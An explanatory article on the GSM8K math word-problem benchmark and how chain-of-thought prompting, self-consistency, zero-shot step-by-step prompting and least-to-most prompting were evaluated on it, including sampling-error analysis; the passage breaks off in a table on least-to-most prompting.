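# GSM8K as the main test of chain-of-thought prompting

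## GSM8K and the best scores on it in 2021

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems in English that OpenAI released in October 2021. Each problem comes with a written solution and a single number as its answer. Researchers use the set to measure how well language models solve problems that take several steps. Between January and May 2022, it became the main test for four methods that get a model to write out its steps before it answers: chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and least-to-most prompting. Some researchers concluded from the large gains that reasoning emerges once a model is big enough. How much the gains prove depends partly on the test itself and on how well earlier methods had scored.

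### Language models, prompts and decoding

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The program writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The first GSM8K scores came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (written 175B). One of its smaller versions has about 6 billion.

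Finetuning and prompting are the two ways to apply a general model to a particular task. Finetuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. It usually requires thousands of labelled examples or more, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. A few-shot prompt contains some solved problems, called exemplars, before the new question. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. A zero-shot prompt has no exemplars, only the question or an instruction.

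The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding method chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after a setting called the temperature, T, has adjusted them. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.7 changes them to about 88% and 12%, and 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling turns into greedy decoding as T approaches zero, which is why papers often write greedy decoding as "T = 0".

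### How OpenAI built the dataset

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) presented GSM8K as a fix for the flaws of existing math datasets. AQuA-RAT had 100,000 problems, but many followed the same templates and the written solutions were poor. ASDiv was clean and varied but had only 2,300 problems, most of them shorter than GSM8K's. MATH had much harder problems, so far beyond the models of the day that progress was difficult to measure.

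GSM8K was designed around four principles. The problems should be of high quality, which ruled out scraping them from the web. They should be diverse, so that a model could not do well on the test by learning a template from the training problems. They should be moderately difficult, taking 2 to 8 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and requiring nothing beyond early algebra, so that a bright middle-school student could solve every one. The solutions should be in ordinary language rather than bare equations. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

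Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organized the rest. Surge AI later published OpenAI's instructions to the writers, which required arithmetic easy enough to do in one's head, an answer that was a single whole number, and a new setting for each problem. OpenAI also supplied starter questions generated by GPT-3, but these so often made no sense that most writers found it easier to start from scratch. To catch accidental repeats, Surge AI computed how similar every pair of problems was and threw out those above a threshold. In one discarded pair, the problems had the same structure, but the first was about the prices of bottles of soda and water and the second was about the prices of pens and pencils.

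Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped any problem whose answers disagreed. Ambiguity was harder to spot than bad arithmetic. In one problem, a boy adds half of his 14 spare blankets to his bed, and each blanket warms him by 3 degrees. The problem asks how much his blankets warm him. The answer is 21 degrees if the bed was bare and 24 if it already had a blanket on it. In a second round of checks on a smaller subset, Cobbe and colleagues still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which would be about 22 problems in a test set of this size. They said subtler errors might be more common, and later researchers did find wrong labels and signs that test problems had leaked into some models' training data.

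One published GSM8K example asks how many cookies each person eats if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person eats 96 / 16 = 6. A child who knows the times tables can do this arithmetic. But the solver has to know what a dozen is, which the problem does not explain, and get three results in a row right, each building on the last. An error in the first step makes the later results wrong too, and a model that writes one token at a time has no built-in way to go back and correct it.

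### Scoring and sampling error

A program finds the final number in the model's text and compares it with the stored answer. The solve rate is the percentage of test problems on which the two match. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), for example, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". Only this number is graded, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps scores the same as a sound one.

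A solve rate is also an estimate, since another 1,319 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the size of the error then follows from elementary statistics. Score each problem 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let p be the share that the model gets right. A single score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

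standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a solve rate of 60% on 1,319 problems, the standard error is √(0.24 / 1319) = 0.0135, or about 1.35 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 57.4% to 62.6%. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Where a test asks several questions about one passage, Miller found that the real standard error can be over three times what the formula gives. Independence is a fair assumption for GSM8K because of the ban on reused settings.

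Comparing two scores takes more care because both have sampling error. If two systems scored 55% and 58% on separate sets of 1,319 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be luck. When both systems answer the same problems, they tend to miss many of the same ones, so part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the same lead is just significant at the 95% level. Papers seldom report that correlation, so gaps of two or three points on GSM8K are best treated as inconclusive. The gaps that made the dataset famous were mostly ten points or more.

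### Finetuning, and why it looked like a dead end

The baseline in the 2021 paper was plain finetuning. Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions, going through the training set 20 times, and then had each model write one solution per test problem with greedy decoding. The models also had a calculator. The training solutions had annotations around each calculation, which the models learned to write. Whenever a model wrote one during the test, a program computed the result and used it in place of the model's own.

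Even so, the 175B model solved only about a third of the test problems. Wang and colleagues report 35%, while *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports 33%. The figures probably differ because the original paper plots the score on a chart without stating the number.

In a side experiment in the same paper, the team finetuned a 6B model to give the final answer without writing any steps first. Its solve rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. By the formula above, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The experiment does not show what caused it. The model could not write out intermediate results during the test, but it had also never seen any in training, and either could have hurt it. Prompting later offered a way to separate the two causes, because it changes what a model writes without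 retraining it.

Cobbe and colleagues found that the solve rates of finetuned models rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. The published scores roughly support this estimate. Going from 6B to 175B parameters, a factor of about 29, raised the solve rate from 20.6% to somewhere between 33% and 35%, or 8 to 10 points for each tenfold increase in size. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the remaining 45 points would take four and a half more increases, which gives a size just short of 10^16. The team also thought the 175B model would need at least a hundred times as many training problems, around 750,000, to reach 80%. They called the extrapolation over model size naive, and it applied only to finetuning one family of models, but it was still a persuasive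 reason to look for another method.

### Verifiers and the 55% record

Their own alternative rested on the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. A verifier is a second model that reads a problem with a candidate solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Finetune a model, the generator, on the training set, but go through it only twice.
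2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 so that they differ.
3. Label each solution right or wrong by its final number alone. This yields close to 750,000 labelled solutions without any further human work.
4. Train the verifier on them.
5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them all with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

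The training in the first step was deliberately short because the verifier can only choose from the generator's 100 samples. With more passes through the data, the generator's single best answer kept improving, but the samples grew more alike, and the chance that at least one of them was right fell.

With a 175B generator and a 175B verifier, the system reached 55%, the record that researchers tried to beat with prompting in 2022. With 6B models, it scored slightly higher than the finetuned 175B model, so adding the verifier raised accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

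The verifiers may not have been checking the mathematics. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. The labels in step 3 also counted a solution as correct if faulty reasoning led to the right number. In the 6B system, the solve rate rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The team reduced this problem by taking a vote on the final number among the highest-ranked solutions instead of returning the top one. With 100 samples, a vote among the top three to five worked best.

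OpenAI compared the result with children's scores in its announcement. A small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds solved 60% of a test drawn from the dataset, and the verifier system solved 55% of the same problems. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of its 540B model, cited 60% as the average for children of that age. The figure is weak evidence for such an average, because it came from student volunteers whom OpenAI described only as a small sample. People can also score higher than 60%, since the problems were meant to be within reach of any bright middle-school student.

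### Why prompting researchers chose it

GSM8K was convenient for testing new kinds of prompts in early 2022. Scores were low, which left room for a method to show a gain. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried five sets of math word problems and had their lowest baseline on GSM8K. Every problem took at least two steps, so a model had intermediate steps to write out. The answers were free-form numbers, which are hard to guess, whereas blind guessing scores 20% on a multiple-choice set with five options, such as AQuA. The training set also included thousands of step-by-step solutions that could be used as exemplars in a prompt.

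OpenAI set the 2021 record on GSM8K, 55%, using 7,473 solved problems, two finetuned models of 175 billion parameters and 100 attempts at every question. In April 2022, Narang and Chowdhery reported 58% from a model with eight exemplars in its prompt.

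## Prompting with worked examples, January 2022

The eight exemplars used for PaLM's 58% score are short problems about trees, parked cars, chocolates and golf balls, with answers that spell out each step. Wei and colleagues at Google wrote them for the January 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Researchers now usually call the method few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, to distinguish it from later versions without exemplars.

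### The eight exemplars

The baseline was standard prompting, in which each exemplar gives a question and its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the steps in between. Here is one of the eight in both formats, slightly reworded:

| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many are left? | The same |
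| Answer | The answer is 39. | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, so together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. The answer is 39. |

The test question comes after the eight exemplars, and the model continues the pattern by writing out steps for that question. It can then use the intermediate results it has written to produce the final number. Under standard prompting, it has to produce the number straight away. A chain of thought also lets the model do more computation on longer problems, since every extra token takes another pass through the network.

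Wei and colleagues used the same eight exemplars on four of their five sets of math problems. AQuA, which is multiple choice, got four exemplars of its own. The team did not tune the wording to raise the scores. The eight exemplars are also easier than the GSM8K problems, which take between two and eight steps. Three of the exemplars take one step and five take two, so for many test problems the model had to write a longer solution than any in its prompt.

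### Large gains, except on one-step problems

These are the GSM8K solve rates of four large models in the paper, all from 2022 and all with greedy decoding:

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B (Google) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 17.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions) | 15.6% | 46.9% | 49.6% |
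| PaLM 540B (Google) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 58.6% |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI, trained on computer code) | 19.7% | 63.1% | 65.4% |

PaLM's gain of 39 points is more than 20 times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it. For the last column, a Python program recomputed every equation in the finished chain and used the corrected results in later equations. This added only two to four points, so most of the remaining errors were not arithmetic mistakes.

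Chain-of-thought prompting brought almost no gains on one-step problems. SingleOp, a part of the MAWPS collection, has problems such as adding 7 bottle caps to 7 others. PaLM solved 94.1% of them with either kind of prompt, and text-davinci-002 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. On MultiArith, a multi-step part of the same collection, text-davinci-002 rose from 33.8% to 91.7% and PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7%.

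A score of 94% leaves little room to improve, which explains some of the contrast. But LaMDA had plenty of room on SingleOp and rose only from 73.2% to 76.2%, a difference within sampling error, while on MultiArith it rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help when a problem takes several steps.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a similar pattern from a general model. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A chain of n steps with m options at each step can reach N = mⁿ answers. Its error is at most the sum of the steps' errors, which is proportional to n × m^(2/d), while the error of a direct answer is proportional to (m^(2/d))ⁿ. If m^(2/d) is 3, a three-step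 chain has a relative error of 9, compared with 27 for the direct answer, and for a single step the two are equal. If m^(2/d) is only 1.5, the three-step chain has a relative error of 4.5, compared with about 3.4 for the direct answer, so writing out the steps increases the error.

Nadgir and colleagues tested the power law on image classification and synthetic data, so applying it to word problems is partly an analogy. Their one piece of evidence from GSM8K is that Qwen3-32B predicted each next token of a written solution with far more certainty than it predicted the answer when it had to give that immediately.

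### How GSM8K became the headline result

GSM8K was the clearest case in which chains of thought took a model from far below a record to above it. The well-known record on GSM8K was 55%, set by OpenAI's finetuned model and verifier. PaLM reached a third of that with standard prompting and passed it with eight worked examples. On SVAMP, another of the five sets, PaLM had already passed the previous best with standard prompting. On AQuA and ASDiv, it fell about two points short even with chains of thought. GSM8K did not show the largest gain in the paper, since text-davinci-002 gained 58 points on MultiArith and 31 on GSM8K.

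This comparison was not available in January. According to the version history in Wei and colleagues' appendix, the first version of the chain-of-thought paper had results only for LaMDA, whose GSM8K score is below 18% even with a calculator and would have been a weak main result. The second version added PaLM. When Narang and Chowdhery announced PaLM on April 4, they used its GSM8K score as their main example of reasoning. The abstract of the final chain-of-thought paper highlights only one experimental result, PaLM's record on GSM8K. GSM8K therefore became the most prominent result between January and April 2022, when a stronger model arrived, with no change to the method.

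Wei and Zhou (2022) repeated the comparison in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, a Google blog post of May 11, and explained that the 58% includes the calculator because OpenAI's system also had one. PaLM set the record by only 1.9 points without the calculator, which is within sampling error, and by 3.6 points with it, which is borderline. The 39-point difference between two prompts for the same model is much stronger evidence for the method.

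### What the control experiments rule out

A prompt with worked steps differs from a standard prompt in several ways. Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences with three altered prompts. They reported exact scores for LaMDA 137B because queries to the larger models were expensive. For comparison, LaMDA scored 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with chains of thought.

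To test whether the model only needs to write down the right equation, the team used exemplars that gave an equation and then the answer, with no sentences. LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than with standard prompting. On SVAMP, whose problems are shorter, it scored 35.1% with the equation alone, close to the 36.7% for full chains of thought and well above the 29.5% for standard prompting. An equation seems to be enough when it follows directly from the question.

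In one GSM8K problem, Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, and the question is how many points he scores in total. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of adding a quarter to the points. With a chain of thought, it first calculated the points for the second half, 4 × 1.25 = 5, and then added 4 to get 9. The faulty equation also equals 9 when calculated correctly, so a calculator would have given the right answer despite the faulty reasoning.

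Another possibility is that the content of the steps is irrelevant and the model benefits only from the extra computation. To test this, the team replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. LaMDA scored 6.4%, which is evidence against a benefit from extra tokens alone. It is weaker evidence about what a model could do after training with dots, because LaMDA had no such training.

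The third altered prompt put the steps after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.1%, losing the gain from worked solutions. If the solutions helped by getting the model to use relevant knowledge, they should have helped in either position, because the prompt contained the same text. The result also bears on OpenAI's 2021 finetuning experiment, which left open whether a model did worse without steps because its training had none or because it could not write any during the test. LaMDA's parameters were the same under every prompt, and this prompt still contained eight worked solutions, so being unable to write the steps before the answer is enough to lose the benefit.

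### How much the choice of exemplars matters

Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them, compared with 14.3% for the original set. It scored 11.1% with a terse version of the original. The team also drew three random sets of eight exemplars from GSM8K's training data, limited to short problems of at most two steps, with solutions written by crowd workers. LaMDA scored 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% with these, so exemplars in the style of the test did no better than problems the researchers had made up. The order of the exemplars hardly affected the scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five random orders.

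Wei and colleagues call the method robust because every version clearly beat standard prompting. The wording still mattered, as the best set of exemplars scored 6.5 points higher than the worst, nearly as much as the 7.8 points that the original exemplars gained over the baseline. Other tasks were more sensitive. When the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, one author's exemplars led to 99.6% accuracy and another's to 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

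### Reading the chains

GSM8K is scored on the final answer alone, so the team read some of the reasoning chains. Of 50 LaMDA chains with the right answer, nearly all had sound logic and arithmetic. Two were right by coincidence according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the problem asks how many stay behind. LaMDA calculated 12 for each group that left, then gave 12 as the final answer, which is correct, without subtracting the two groups from 36.

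The 50 chains with wrong answers split almost evenly. In 46% of them, a small repair would have been enough:

- 8% had only an arithmetic error.
- 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise correct line of reasoning.
- 22% lacked one step. For example, the model worked out that a second recipe has 40 instructions and forgot to add the 20 in the first.

The other 54% misread the problem or were incoherent. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 and got 80 silver coins and 30 gold, but the correct number of gold coins is 70.

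LaMDA solved only one problem in seven, presumably the easier ones, and a free-form number is hard to get right by chance. This makes it less impressive that nearly all of its correct answers came with correct steps. A reader also can't tell from the text how the network arrived at an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that chains of thought imitate the way people reason, but left open whether the network is actually "reasoning".

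### What the exemplars contribute

It is natural to suppose that the model learns from the exemplars how to solve word problems. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by spoiling them. They took the eight exemplars, lightly edited, and rewrote the steps so that they no longer led to the answer. In the chocolate problem, the new steps compute that Leah's sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, add the 35 that the two ate to get 45, and subtract a 6 that comes from nowhere to arrive at 39. The team ran text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K test problems with this prompt and several others:

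| Steps in the exemplars | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but about the question | 39.5% |
| Valid, but in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| About other things and other numbers | 11.0% |

When the exemplars contained nonsensical steps, text-davinci-002 kept 24 of the 33 points it had gained with valid ones. The chains it wrote looked the same as usual, and when its answer was right, its steps were almost always sound. It did matter that the exemplars' steps addressed the question and came in a sensible order. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to reason during training and that the exemplars mostly showed it what form its output should take. They also found that the original GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters but no training to follow instructions, gained little from chains of thought. This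 fits their conclusion, since the exemplars could not supply the ability to reason by themselves.

They probably played down validity too much. On 196 problems, exactly one of the two prompts, valid or invalid, led to the right answer. The invalid prompt succeeded on 62 of these, which they take as a sign that valid steps have no strong connection with good answers. But the valid prompt succeeded on the other 134, and a split that uneven would hardly ever occur by chance. In 2022, correct exemplars led to scores about nine points higher than incorrect ones did.

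Exemplars may no longer help newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without exemplars on open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, an instruction that Kojima and colleagues had popularized in May 2022, and to put its final answer in a box. Exemplars seemed to help at first, but the scoring caused this. Common evaluation programs take the last number in the output as the answer, and they often misread the boxed answers that models gave when they had no exemplars to imitate. Even exemplars with the question and steps blanked out raised scores if they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompt without exemplars did as well as the others or better in most cases.

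They then tried five published methods for choosing exemplars and varied the number of exemplars, but the gains were at best around 0.2 points. Exemplars with solutions written by much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than the traditional ones but seldom beat using no exemplars. Replacing half of an exemplar's tokens with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, and the least difference for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B.

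Some older and weaker models, Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve clearly with exemplars, even under the corrected scoring, so the 2022 gains may not have been an artifact. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models learned these patterns of reasoning in training, while older ones needed them in the prompt.

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on newer models, as a side check in a study of reworded GSM8K problems. Nine models averaged 89.57% with an eight-exemplar chain-of-thought prompt and 89.86% with no exemplars. They used only 100 of the test problems, so a single model's score has a standard error of about three points. They could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the 31 to 43 points that the strongest models of 2022 gained. The prompt without exemplars scored half a point higher on paraphrased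 problems and 0.9 points lower on versions with new names and numbers.

Exemplars can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how models trained to reason at length copy steps from an exemplar that merely resembles the question. In one case, the exemplar and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The exemplar was about making two four-digit numbers as close as possible, and the model applied the exemplar's rule of thumb about sums near 18 to a question about divisibility by 22.

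Writing out the steps still improves results on GSM8K. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two small open models on GSM8K without exemplars, asking either for steps or for the answer alone. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with steps and 8.7% without, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. Without steps, these models do about as badly as the very large models of 2022 did under standard prompting.

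## Voting, prompting without examples and splitting problems, March to May 2022

The chain-of-thought scores of early 2022 all came from prompts with worked examples and from greedy decoding, which gave the model one attempt at each question. Between March and May, three more methods changed parts of this set-up. Self-consistency takes a vote over many attempts, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting drops the examples, and least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller ones before solving it.

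### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in March. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt, in this case the eight exemplars from January.
2. Sample many chains of thought for the same question instead of decoding one greedily.
3. Ignore the steps and return the most common final answer.

If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers of m samples, the method returns

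answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when sample i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another put the second stop at mile 60 − 15 = 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both chains count as votes for 25, even though they reached it differently.

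The probability that a model gives a certain answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, which may lead to an answer that is improbable overall. Voting estimates the sums from sampled chains and picks the answer with the largest. Wang and colleagues expected this to help because correct chains all end in the same number, while faulty ones tend to end in different numbers. Suppose a single sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving the most common wrong one, with the rest spread thinly over many others. A vote among 40 samples would then be right about 95% of the time.

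With 40 samples per question, GSM8K scores rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B, from 60.1% to 78.0% for code-davinci-002, and from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA 137B. The score of UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The highest of these scores is 23 points above the record OpenAI set with its verifier in 2021.

Sampling different chains of thought helped more than varying the prompt. When the team took a vote over greedy answers from 40 different orderings of the exemplars, LaMDA reached only 19.2%. A vote over three different sets of exemplars gave 18.6%.

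Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain did not help either. PaLM scored 74.1% with weights adjusted for chain length, about the same as with equal votes. Without the adjustment it scored 59.9%, because every extra token lowers a chain's probability and short chains get too much weight. The adjusted probabilities were nearly equal for all chains, so they could hardly separate right solutions from wrong ones. Agreement among the samples was a better guide, since answers were right more often when a larger share of samples agreed. Low agreement can therefore be used as a sign that the model's uncertainty is high.

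Drawing 40 samples takes about 40 times as much computation as drawing one. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10, which brought most of the gain.

### When voting cannot help

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and the right answer must be the most common one. As the number of samples grows, the solve rate approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most probable answer. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, taking more samples lowers the chance of success from 30% towards zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made two small models less accurate on most of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

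Voting can also make small models lose right answers on GSM8K. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with a vote among five samples on 200 of the test problems. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, voting changed 12% of the answers from wrong to right and 10.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.5 points, or three problems. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 11% and 4%. In the pooled results from GSM8K and harder math problems, 80% to 90% of the right answers lost through voting were replaced by an answer with at most two of the five votes. Using more samples may not fix this, because the right answer was often among the five and still lost.

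Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the parameters the same. He drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, GSM8K not among them, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For wrong answers of 40, 40, 40 and 45, for example, half of the possible pairs match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised the share of matching pairs for Qwen3-8B from 38% to 51%, and the share rose in all ten comparisons. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer problems for a vote to decide.

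Stronger models may give the same answer in every sample, in which case voting changes nothing. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 97.4% of the questions on an official law school admission test correctly, both with one sample and with a vote among five. On the questions it missed, it gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found a small gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. A second model chose among the solutions, so this was not strictly voting. Loo considers the extra samples wasteful, but they removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, which could be worth the cost where mistakes are expensive.

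### "Let's think step by step"

Worked exemplars take effort to write, and they have to suit the task. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced them with a phrase. Their method uses two prompts:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continues with its reasoning.
2. The second prompt contains all of the text so far, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with a number.

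The second prompt is used because no exemplars show the model how its answer should end. A program takes the first number in the model's reply to this prompt. Both stages use greedy decoding.

On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 solved 10.4% of the problems when asked for the answer directly and 40.7% when the prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step". It scored 41.3% with two worked examples, so the phrase helped about as much as they did. It scored 48.7% with the eight worked examples and 51.5% with those examples and the phrase together. Google's PaLM 540B rose from 12.5% to 43.0% with the phrase, so the gain did not depend on OpenAI's training methods.

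With greedy decoding, PaLM scored 14 points lower when prompted with "Let's think step by step" alone than with exemplars. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over sampled chains, narrowed the gap to four or five points. PaLM then scored about 70% with the phrase alone and 74.4% with exemplars.

Exemplars for the wrong task could be worse than none. On the multi-step problems of MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% with the phrase and no exemplars, but 27.0% with worked exemplars from a test of common sense. With the phrase, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one. In other cases it only restated the question.

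### Does the exact phrase matter?

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases, but on MultiArith and not on GSM8K. These are some of the results for text-davinci-002 in 2022:

| Phrase | MultiArith solve rate |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
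| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, while irrelevant or misleading ones did not. Wording still made a large difference among the helpful phrases. Adding "step by step" to "Let's think" raised the score by 21 points. The phrases might have ranked differently on GSM8K.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) later automated the search in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* by showing language models earlier phrases with their scores and having them propose new ones. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", compared with 71.8% for the 2022 phrase. Such a search finds the best wording for one model and one test, which may not be the best for another model.

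In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got models to write out steps without asking for them. They recorded the internal activity of six models on GSM8K training problems, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. They broke the activity down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were much more active when the prompt asked for steps. The team then asked for a direct answer and increased the activity of one or a few of these features while the model produced its first token.

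The models began to reason, and their GSM8K scores rose. Llama 3.1 8B went from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked for steps. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46.7% to 88.8%, compared with 96.1% when asked for steps, and its outputs were a fifth as long. Gemma 3 12B fell further short, scoring 70.9% compared with 92.7% when asked for steps.

Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B lowered its score with a step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the model wrote about as much text as before. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because suppressing 25 features could have damaged the model in other ways.

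Prompts such as "Solve carefully" and "Explain how" activated the same feature in Llama 3.1 8B as a request for steps, sometimes more strongly, and led to similar scores. For this model, the exact wording seems to matter less than whether it triggers reasoning. The results also fit what Wang, Min and colleagues concluded from their faulty exemplars in 2022, that a prompt mostly brings out an ability the model already has.

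### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting often works badly when the test problems are harder than the exemplars. In May 2022, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first lists simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, and each prompt includes the answers so far. The name comes from educational psychology, where it refers to helping a student learn a skill through a graded series of prompts.

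For GSM8K, the team combined both stages in one prompt with a single exemplar. Their baseline used the same exemplar without the list of subproblems. Slightly reworded, the two look like this:

| | Chain-of-thought prompting | Least-to-most prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have in total? | The same |
| Subproblems | None | 1. How many apples does Anna have? 2. How many do the two have in total? |
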